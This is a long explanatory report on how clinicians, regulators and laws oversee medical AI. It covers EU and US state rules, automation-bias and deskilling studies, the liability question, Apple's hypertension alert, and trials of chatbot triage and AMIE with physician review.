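- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case
- stop the system safely

The Act requires oversight to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. It refers to "natural persons" rather than clinicians, and does not require them to see each output before it takes effect. Only remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, has a fixed rule that two people must confirm the result. A hospital could therefore probably use software that clears scans by itself, as long as trained staff monitored it and could switch it off.

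Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system may be dangerous, the deployer must suspend its use and alert the maker and the authorities. A hospital that assigned oversight to a radiologist but allowed no time for it would arguably be in breach, although the Act does not specify how much time is enough.

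Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when AI helps make decisions about them, but only for the uses the Act lists separately. That list includes emergency triage but not mammogram reading. People who use AI in their private lives do not count as deployers, so when someone consults a symptom checker at home, only the maker has oversight duties.

The postponement to 2028 for medical devices became law on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. The same amendments soften a separate duty on AI literacy, so makers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient. According to another law firm, Taylor Wessing, the Commission will be able to limit AI Act requirements that duplicate the device rules, so some details may change before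 2028.

Many hospitals need the extra time. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The duty concerning automation bias may be the hardest to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts the burden on makers and does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. A maker that prints a warning in the manual still can't stop a hospital from giving each reviewer 200 scans a day. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly measurements of how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that an override button exists and that staff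 have attended a course, but testing whether they would press the button when the software is wrong requires showing them wrong outputs.

### Two American states

California does not require clinicians to review AI-written messages to patients, but it exempts reviewed messages from its disclosure rule. Under that rule, a health facility, clinic, physician's office or group practice that uses generative AI to communicate with patients about their clinical information must say that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) listed the rule as existing law in August. Legalfina's *Section § 1339.75*, a copy of the statute, states that neither duty applies if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. JD Supra's *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI* explains that the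 rule does not cover messages about scheduling and billing.

The exemption creates an incentive for cursory review, because a nurse who skims a message for three seconds may remove the need for a label that would have made the patient more careful. The lawyer Carolyn Metnick advises providers not to let review become a rubber stamp, and mentions concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

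Illinois is stricter, but only about therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, according to Plural's summary of the bill, *Therapy Resources Oversight* (2025). The professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Illinois bans AI therapy without clinician oversight* reports that the law still allows AI for administrative and supplementary tasks.

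| | Population screening | Use by trained health workers | Direct use by patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covers makers and screening programmes | Covers makers and hospitals | Covers makers, and clinics that provide the tool |
| California | Covers AI-written messages, such as a result letter | Covers AI-written messages to patients | Covers a clinic's chatbot but not a technology company's own |
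| Illinois | Does not apply | Covers therapists | Bars AI therapy without a licensed professional |

The FDA's exemption for decision support requires that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but it doesn't require anyone to do so.

### How much error is left after the review?

Residual error is the error that remains after a human reviews the AI's output. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and the AI misses 10 of them. A reviewer who catches 80% of those misses leaves 2 missed cases, while one who catches 30% leaves 7.

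Reviewers can also overrule the AI when it is right. The table assumes that each reviewer wrongly dismisses 5 of the 90 correct flags.

| | AI misses left uncorrected | Correct flags dismissed | Total cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reviewer who catches 80% | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Reviewer who catches 30% | 7 | 5 | 12 |

The second reviewer leaves more patients undiagnosed than the AI would have alone. This becomes more likely as the AI improves. If the AI missed only 2 of the 100 cases, even the first reviewer would catch fewer than 2 of them on average, and dismissing 2 of the 98 correct flags would cancel out that gain.

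Review may still help overall because it removes false alarms. Suppose the AI also flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients, and the second reviewer dismisses half of these false alarms without adding any. If one miss is as bad as 9 false alarms, avoiding 45 false alarms makes up for 5 misses, more than the 2 extra misses. If one miss is as bad as 30 false alarms, avoiding 45 makes up for only 1.5 misses, and the hospital would do better without this reviewer.

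To catch the 10 misses, the reviewer has to look through the 820 patients the AI has cleared. The AI is wrong about 1 in 82 of these patients, and the better software would be wrong about 1 in 406 of the patients it cleared. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health-care quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system rarely makes mistakes, and then overlook the few it does make. A catch rate measured with one version of a program may therefore be too high for a more accurate version.

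### What clinicians do with wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first 10 ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

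| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the advice was right | Rated correctly when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect a catch rate. If 10 errors reached these radiologists, the inexperienced ones would leave 8 uncorrected and the very experienced ones 5 or 6. But the experiment can't show how they would have done without advice, and no patient's health depended on the answers. Errors were also much more common than they should be in a product a hospital has tested. That could have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be in practice, in which case they would catch even fewer errors there.

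Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. Half received the model's ordinary advice, and the rest received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 85% on average and the second scored 73%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Both groups received sound advice on the other three cases, so the loss on the cases with flawed advice was probably about twice as large. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically.

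Wrong AI advice can make health professionals less accurate than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy well below its starting level. Correct recommendations made an accurate decision ten times as likely, though this probably refers to the odds, since accuracy can't rise tenfold unless it starts at 10% or lower. The review adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Explanations don't reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

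The doctors who gain most from good AI advice may also be harmed most by bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. The gains shrank markedly when the model's answers were biased, and making the model reason further did not restore them.

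### Is a clinician with AI better than AI alone?

In a trial published in 2024, 50 American physicians worked through written cases using their usual resources, either with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it. Physicians with access therefore gained only about an eighth of what they would have gained by matching the model's score, which means they ignored or overruled much of its correct advice, or never asked for it.

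The trial used an older model, and written cases tend to favour AI. But the gap persists with newer models. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) says that AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but adds that these tasks don't cover all of clinical practice.

Cardiologists in a more recent randomised trial did better as reviewers. They used AMIE, a medical language model from Google, to assess patients with complex heart disease. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the model's responses, such as a finding that the patient's heart scan did not explicitly mention. They usually identified the fabrications, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AI than without it. The 6.5% excludes any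 fabrications the cardiologists missed. Even so, the trial is good evidence that review can work when the reviewer knows the field and can compare the output with the original test results.

The community health workers in Kano, who filtered advice poorly, had neither advantage to the same degree. The results of all these trials depend on whether the reviewer knows enough to disagree with the AI for the right reasons. A hospital can learn whether its own arrangement improves on AI alone only by comparing the two directly, not by comparing doctors with and without AI.

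### Checking a note from memory

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the clinical note. In Britain they typically do not count as medical devices, and many people see note-taking as a low-risk use of AI. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026) argues that the clinician's check of every draft, which is usually offered as reassurance, is fragile.

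An omission can be harder to notice than a fabricated symptom because nothing on the page points to it. A change in meaning can also be easy to miss. Suppose a doctor says "we could consider stopping the tablets", and the AI's draft note records that the patient will stop them. The sentence looks professional and concerns the right tablets, so the doctor can catch the mistake only by remembering the conversation, perhaps after a dozen similar ones that day. If the doctor misses it, a pharmacist or another clinic that wasn't part of the conversation has to resolve the confusion.

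Clinics buy AI scribes to save time, which discourages careful review. If a clinic expects to save ten minutes per patient, a doctor who spends six of them checking the draft looks inefficient. Preston and colleagues cite research across industries suggesting that neither training nor accountability is a viable strategy against overreliance. They would rather have organisations decide when the review happens, how long it should take and what information the reviewer can use. In some settings, they would have the clinician write the important judgments and let the software help with the rest.

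### Can clinicians lose the skill to check?

To overrule the AI, a reviewer must know what the right answer looks like. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined whether doctors lose this knowledge after they start using AI. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after.

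In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. All 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience does not explain the fall. But the study was not randomized, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. The result is a serious warning, but it does not prove that AI caused the decline.

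The detection rate fell by about a fifth. If loss of skill reduced reviewers' catch rates by the same proportion, a reviewer who initially caught 80% of the AI's misses would catch about 63%, and nearly 4 of every 10 misses would remain instead of 2. The hospital might not notice, since the AI's own accuracy would be unchanged.

*The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* recommends that doctors set aside time for "AI-free" practice and use simulations and case discussions to keep their skills. Trainees who rely on AI may never acquire those skills. Preston and colleagues point out that writing a note helps junior doctors organise their reasoning, and that they get less of this practice if software writes the first draft.

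### Who is responsible for what the reviewer misses?

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that the usual arrangement shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. It describes a specialist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the specialist accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If the specialist overrides it, they must document and justify the decision and reassure the patient. If the AI then turns out to be right, the patient will have suffered from a late diagnosis and the specialist may be liable.

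Accepting the flag is therefore often safer for the doctor, even if it is worse for the patient. Fear of liability could make even a doctor who does not trust the software defer to it, as automation bias would. The arrangement also assumes that clinicians who are short of time can reliably correct systems whose workings they can't see.

The National Commission in Britain shares part of this concern. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* quotes a reaction to the Commission's 2026 report from Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims. Medical Protection welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become a "liability sink", absorbing the blame when AI goes wrong. It agreed that professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage, but was disappointed that the report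 made no specific recommendations on product liability law. Medical Protection has an interest in limiting doctors' liability, but the principle is sound, since a doctor can't prevent an error that even an attentive reviewer would miss.

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor Nicholson Price likewise argues that the idea that physicians have final responsibility poorly reflects modern medicine. Price cites a growing body of research showing that clinicians are ill prepared to oversee AI.

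*Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* explains that, under current law, a physician who uses decision support may be responsible for an error as the final decision-maker. A hospital may share liability if it deploys untested tools or fails to train its staff, and a developer may be liable for a flawed system. A reasonable division would hold each party liable for what it could have prevented. The physician would be liable for ignoring an obvious mistake, the hospital for allowing only 20 seconds to check a complicated scan, and the developer for an error hidden in the software. Some developers already go further. The developer of IDx-DR, for example, accepts liability for its software's performance.

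If Preston and colleagues are right that accountability does little to prevent overreliance, patients would lose little protection if doctors were held less accountable. If they are wrong, doctors might check less carefully.

### What a clinician adds besides catching errors

Supporters of review reply that it has other purposes. *News and views*, which discusses AI in dentistry, makes the usual argument that a human brings professional judgment, context and accountability. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, distinguish four questions in any medical decision: what is true, what ought to be done, who the patient is as a person, and what the evidence means in this particular situation. An AI that answers the first correctly may still leave the others open. For example, it may be right that a 90-year-old has a slow-growing cancer, but the patient may prefer to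 spend the summer at home rather than have surgery.

Consent is another reason to involve a person. Someone has to explain the options, say what part AI played and find out what the patient wants. The patient also needs someone to go back to if the treatment goes badly.

These are good reasons to keep clinicians in contact with patients, but they don't show that a clinician should approve each AI output. A doctor at an American clinic can explain the result of an autonomous eye test and arrange the referral without interpreting the images. A radiologist who reads screening mammograms can be held to account but never meets the women, and so adds little context and doesn't obtain their consent. The argument for clinician approval is strongest for treatment decisions, where the right answer depends on the patient's wishes.

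Tambone and colleagues themselves say that meaningful oversight takes more than the presence of a human. *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, goes further and describes human-in-the-loop oversight as more symbolic reassurance than real protection. That description is fair when the clinician has no realistic chance of finding a mistake, but the cardiology trial suggests it may be too broad.

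### How to make the check work better

Clinicians can reduce automation bias by recording their own opinion before they see the AI's, so that its answer doesn't shape their first impression. Earlier advice carries more risk. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, reported a sign of overreliance when AI made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information. MASAI partly followed the first-opinion method by holding back the AI's marks, but not its score.

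Requiring clinicians to form an opinion before seeing the AI's advice can also make them stubborn. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI. Those who had to commit to a reading before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Requiring a first opinion is therefore most useful where following bad advice is the main danger, and less useful where clinicians already ignore good advice, as they often did at Penda Health. It also takes nearly as much time as working without AI.

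Selective review saves time by sending clinicians only the cases most likely to contain a mistake. In the earlier example, a reviewer who hurried through all 820 cleared patients and caught 30% of the software's 10 misses would leave 7 undetected. Suppose the reviewer instead checked only the 100 cleared patients with the lowest confidence scores, and 6 of the 10 misses were among them. The reviewer could spend eight times as long on each patient. At a catch rate of 80%, about 5 misses would remain, including 4 that no reviewer would see because the software gave those wrong results high confidence scores. The hospital should therefore also have a reviewer check a random sample of the other cleared patients.

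*Balancing Innovation and Control* suggests matching the amount of oversight to the potential harm, since having a human check every output is not always practical or necessary. For example, a hospital might have a clinician approve every dose change but check only a sample of diet leaflets. Review also has to happen early enough to protect the patient, and a physician who reads a chatbot conversation the next day may be too late.

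Seeded test cases are cases with known answers that a hospital mixes into reviewers' ordinary work, some with deliberately wrong AI output. Airport security does something similar when it projects images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. The method measures the catch rate directly and may keep reviewers alert, but a precise estimate requires many cases. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If the reviewer catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. The hospital should use old or invented cases and remove them before anyone acts on them, because a planted error in a real patient's record could do harm.

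These methods achieve little if reviewers lack time or authority. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that names four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. The time needed is easy to underestimate. If a doctor sees 25 patients a day and needs two minutes to check each AI draft, the clinic has to set aside 50 minutes a day, which may be most of the time the software was supposed to save. Authority matters most for junior staff. A nurse who must phone a busy consultant before overriding an alert will probably override fewer alerts, even when they are wrong.

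The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes Price's short-term response to these limits, which is for hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear and limited roles, with training and continued monitoring, so that oversight does not crowd out their other work. For example, a pharmacist can finish checking that a dose suits the patient's kidney function, but can't finish a task as broad as making sure the AI is safe.

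Even a well-prepared reviewer cannot detect some errors by checking one case at a time. If a program gives one ethnic group risk scores that are slightly too low, each score may look reasonable, and the pattern appears only in the results of thousands of patients. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes several layers of oversight. A radiologist might correct individual reports in real time, while developers watch for a decline in the software's performance over months and a compliance officer makes sure the hospital acts on what they find.

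Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A hospital can apply this test by recording how often reviewers override the AI and following up both those patients and a sample of patients whose AI results were accepted. If reviewers rarely correct an AI error and often override correct results, the hospital should redesign the review or use the clinicians' time for something else.

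## What standard applies when AI advises patients directly?

Three types of product advise patients directly, usually with no clinician to correct a mistake. They differ in how closely anyone examines them before release.

| | Regulated app or wearable | General chatbot | Chatbot run by a health service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Apple's high blood pressure alert | ChatGPT | AMIE, in a trial at a Boston clinic |
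| Stated purpose | One medical task | Almost any question | Tasks the service chooses, such as taking a history |
| Who checks it before release | A device regulator | Possibly no medical regulator | The service, and a regulator if it is a device |
| Who sees the advice | The user | The user | The user and, in some designs, a clinician |

### Why the most popular products may get the least review

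ChatGPT probably advises far more people about their health than any regulated app does. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* cites an OpenAI figure of around 40 million US adults a day, presumably for ChatGPT as a whole. *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its version for health questions, in January 2026 and at first opened it only to a small group of users.

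A general chatbot may still avoid premarket review, because device rules depend on the intended use. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ChatGPT Health judges urgency. In the published peer reviews, one reviewer pointed out that OpenAI explicitly says the tool is not for diagnosis or treatment, and that press releases described it as recommending "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Advice about where to seek care is not strictly a diagnosis, but a patient can die if it is wrong.

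Other consumer products avoid review through the FDA's general wellness policy, which the agency updated on 6 January 2026. By law, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease is not a device. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) also covers low-risk products whose makers say that a healthy lifestyle may reduce the risk of a chronic disease or help people live well with it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that the FDA exercises enforcement discretion over this second group, so it could change its approach. The policy does not establish that any of these products works.

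Some wearables also qualify. A wristband can estimate blood pressure with an optical sensor if the maker has validated the values, and the maker's own testing can count as validation. The wristband can also suggest that the wearer see a health professional, as long as the message doesn't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. An alert about possible hypertension therefore needs FDA review, while a vaguer message from a similar sensor may not. The vaguer message isn't obviously safer, since it gives the wearer less idea of what to do. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, a law firm's analysis, says the January changes add some flexibility but are not a wholesale revision.

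The policy doesn't mention chatbots. Advice about chest pain doesn't fit its definition of wellness, so a company that advertised a chatbot for this purpose could not rely on the policy. However, a general chatbot can give such advice without being advertised for it.

A disclaimer helps the maker show what a product is for, but it doesn't make the advice more accurate or, according to the FDA's August discussion paper, less directive. A disclaimer is more useful to patients if it warns of a particular error. For example, Apple reminds users during set-up that not everyone with hypertension will get a notification.

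### Why regulators accepted a watch that misses most cases

In September 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared Apple's Hypertension Notification Feature for sale without a prescription. It is for people aged 22 and over who are not pregnant and have never been diagnosed with hypertension (high blood pressure). An optical sensor in the Apple Watch records how blood flows under the skin. The software scores short samples of this signal, averages the scores over 30 days and alerts the wearer if the average is above a threshold, but it never shows a blood pressure reading.

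The FDA found Apple's feature substantially equivalent to hospital software that clinicians use to check ECGs for signs of a heart-muscle disease. Lay people use Apple's feature, but the agency did not treat this as a new intended use.

In Apple's study, 2,229 people wore the watch for 30 days and measured their own blood pressure with a cuff. Of the 1,863 who provided enough data, 585 had hypertension, and the watch alerted 241 of them, a sensitivity of 41.2%. It did not alert 1,179 of the 1,278 people without hypertension, a specificity of 92.3%. For stage 2 hypertension, the more severe kind, sensitivity was 53.7%.

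These results exceeded the study's goals of 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity, according to the *Review Summary* (2026) from the PMDA, Japan's device regulator. By contrast, the IDx-DR trial of eye screening had to show a sensitivity above 75%, far above what the watch achieved.

Apple (2025) says it chose the operating threshold to keep false alarms low while still notifying a significant portion of people with hypertension. This makes sense for a product with so many users. If ten million people without hypertension turned the feature on, a specificity of 92.3% would produce about 770,000 false alarms in the first month, compared with two million at a specificity of 80%. A missed case is also less urgent than it would be for many other diseases, because hypertension usually causes damage over years.

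False alarms could still build up, since the software makes a new assessment every 30 days. In a two-year study with six of these assessments, long-term specificity was 86.4%. If the errors had been independent, specificity would have fallen to about 62%, so the false alarms mostly went to the same people. The software may also repeatedly miss the same people, in which case wearing the watch for longer would not help many of them.

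Apple says the feature is unlike a screening or diagnostic test because it works in the background. That justifies low sensitivity only if wearers still have their blood pressure checked as often as before. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026) describes an analysis that used a national health survey to estimate what an alert, or the lack of one, means at different ages.

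| Chance of undiagnosed hypertension | Under 30 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the feature | 14% | 45% |
| After an alert | 47% | 81% |
| With no alert | 10% | 34% |

An alert is a good reason for a cuff measurement at any age, but a third of the older users who get no alert have hypertension anyway. The table's figures would hold if the feature were equally accurate at every age. In Apple's study, it was more sensitive and less specific for people aged 60 and over, so their chance of having hypertension, with or without an alert, may differ slightly from the table's figures.

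False reassurance is a bigger problem for people who have regular check-ups than for people who rarely see a doctor. Suppose 1,000 people aged 60 and over wear the watch, and 450 of them have undiagnosed hypertension. The watch alerts 185 of the 450, who all then get a cuff measurement, and misses 265. If half of the 450 would have had a check anyway, the watch increases the number who get one unless the share of the 265 who do so falls from 50% to about 15%. If 80% would have had a check anyway, a fall from 80% to 66% is enough to cancel the benefit.

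### What happened when the public used chatbots

A conversation leaves more room for misunderstanding than an alert does. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They then chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

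Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Models alone | People using the models | Control group |
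|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Below 34.5% | Better than people using the models |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Below 44.2% | About the same as people using the models |

The models alone were much better than their users at naming conditions, but their advantage in judging urgency was smaller. Llama 3 alone chose the right level of care only 48.8% of the time, not significantly more often than its users did.

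Correct answers seem to have been lost both during the conversations and afterwards, when users gave their final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. In 16 of 30 closely examined conversations, the user's first message left out important information. More than half of the models' correct suggestions were then missing from users' final answers. On average, the models suggested 2.2 possible conditions, of which only a third were relevant, and users were hardly better than chance at choosing among them.

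Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two users described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other received the correct advice to get emergency care.

Testing the models without people did not reveal these problems. The models did well on medical exam questions about the same conditions, but their scores mostly did not predict how well users would do. Simulated patients, played by a language model, got better results than the human participants, and their results varied much less.

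The participants were not ill, and someone in pain might describe symptoms more fully or less clearly. All three models are more than two years old, so the percentages do not describe current chatbots. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. A more capable model might ask better questions and give one clear recommendation, and its maker could show this by repeating the study.

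### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a newer product. On 9–11 January 2026 they gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases, based on 30 scenarios with and without measurements such as blood tests. The study log lists the underlying model as gpt-5-mini. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, any obstacle to getting care, and whether the prompt included a remark that might sway the judgment. This produced 960 responses. Half of them concerned cases with a single correct answer:

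| Correct advice | Scenarios | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department | 2 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 52% under-triage rate for emergencies that news reports highlighted comes from only two scenarios. For a worsening asthma attack, 28 of 32 responses were not urgent enough, and for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, 5 of 32 were not urgent enough. When a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The tool advised emergency care in all 128 responses to these added scenarios.

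The under-triage rate across all six emergencies was 17% (33 of 192), but this figure also depends on which cases the researchers chose. The 16 versions add little evidence, because the changes rarely affected the answer. The study does show that the tool could recognise textbook emergencies and still give dangerous advice about one that was developing gradually. In one explanation, the tool told the asthma patient that "this is unstable and needs prompt treatment", yet recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

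Reviewers also objected that real users would not write such orderly prompts. The prompt made the tool choose one of four letters, even if it would normally have asked a question first. OpenAI also objected that it built the tool for conversations with several turns, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that real users often give less complete information, so the tool might do worse in practice, but they acknowledged that only a direct test could show this. Both sides could be right. Follow-up questions could recover missing facts, but the Oxford participants often left facts out even in a conversation.

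Over-triage was common too. For patients who could safely stay at home, the advice was too urgent in 34% of responses when the prompt included measurements and in 95% when it did not. Most people at home have no recent blood tests, so the second figure may be closer to their experience. Some of this caution is reasonable, since one of the four scenarios was bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult, which many people would want a doctor to check. But if millions of users got such advice, they could fill appointments that sicker patients need.

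The study tested one version of the tool over three days. OpenAI can replace the underlying model at any time, so these error rates may not apply to later versions. The researchers plan to test updated versions, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

### Mental health chatbots and users in crisis

Marketing matters particularly for mental health apps. Under the wellness policy, a maker can say that an app helps people manage stress, but claiming that it helps treat an anxiety disorder takes the app outside the policy. Two apps that hold nearly the same conversations could therefore face different rules, and someone with severe depression might use either.

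The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025. The FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, and then how the risks would change if people could get it without a prescription. In that case, there might be no one to confirm the diagnosis or notice that the user was getting worse.

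Some states, such as Illinois, restrict AI therapy, but people also mention suicidal thoughts to chatbots that aren't sold as therapy. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT Health would show its crisis banner, which directs users to support, in seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in only 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario where the patient had identified a method, it appeared in all 16 responses without test results and none of the 16 with them. In two other scenarios where the patient had identified a method, it never appeared.

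The written advice may still have urged these users to get help. In the psychiatric cases with one correct answer, only 1 of 64 responses was not urgent enough. But adding a blood test should not make a banner disappear.

A strict standard for missed crises is easier to justify than one for missed diagnoses in general, because a needless banner does little harm. If missing a crisis is 1,000 times as bad as showing the banner unnecessarily, then by the earlier formula the chatbot should show it whenever the chance of a crisis is above about 0.1%. This reasoning applies equally to a therapy app, a wellness app and a general chatbot. It applies less to responses that could do more harm, such as calling the police to the user's home.

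### How a doctor can approve the advice later

A health service can have a clinician check a chatbot's advice without attending the conversation. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe g-AMIE, a version of Google's AMIE that works in this way:

1. The AI takes the patient's history by text. It starts with broad questions, draws up a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow the list.
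2. Before the patient sees each reply, a second AI component checks it and tries to remove individual advice, such as a diagnosis or a recommended treatment.
3. The AI summarises the history, asks the patient to correct it and says that a physician will review the conversation.
4. The AI writes a medical note for the physician and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and plan.
5. The physician reviews the note, the draft message and the full conversation, and edits the note and message where necessary.
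6. The physician either authorises the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

In a test with 60 scenarios, g-AMIE, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, took histories from actors playing patients. Twenty early-career physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants also took histories under the same restrictions. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the cases without knowing whether an AI or a person had taken the history.

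The AI withheld individual advice in 90% of consultations, but the check missed some advice in the other 10%. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 82% of scenarios, compared with 53% for the physicians and 63% for the other group. The reviewing physicians spent about 40% less time than physicians spent on full text consultations in an earlier study.

Their edits did not make the diagnoses more accurate overall. Independent raters judged that the edits improved the AI's diagnoses in about 7% of scenarios and made them worse in 22%. The edits had other uses, such as adding advice to seek more urgent care. The raters considered the final decision about the patient good in only half of the AI's cases, but this was a larger share than in either clinician group.

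Vedadi and colleagues caution that the study probably underestimates clinicians, who were not used to working this way. The AI covered 64% of the warning signs that each scenario listed as important. That was more than either group of clinicians covered, but a physician is unlikely to notice a symptom that the AI never asked about.

Patients have to wait for the review, so a service that uses this arrangement also needs an exception for emergencies and a time limit for the physician.

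### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred patients used it up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. Their clinicians received the conversation and a summary beforehand. The first 50 conversations used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest used the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash.

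The patients saw the possible diagnoses before any physician had edited them, so this was not a test of g-AMIE's delayed review. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger or distress. The physicians stopped none of the 100 chats but spoke up three times. They asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, clarified when a patient should get emergency care, and corrected a date.

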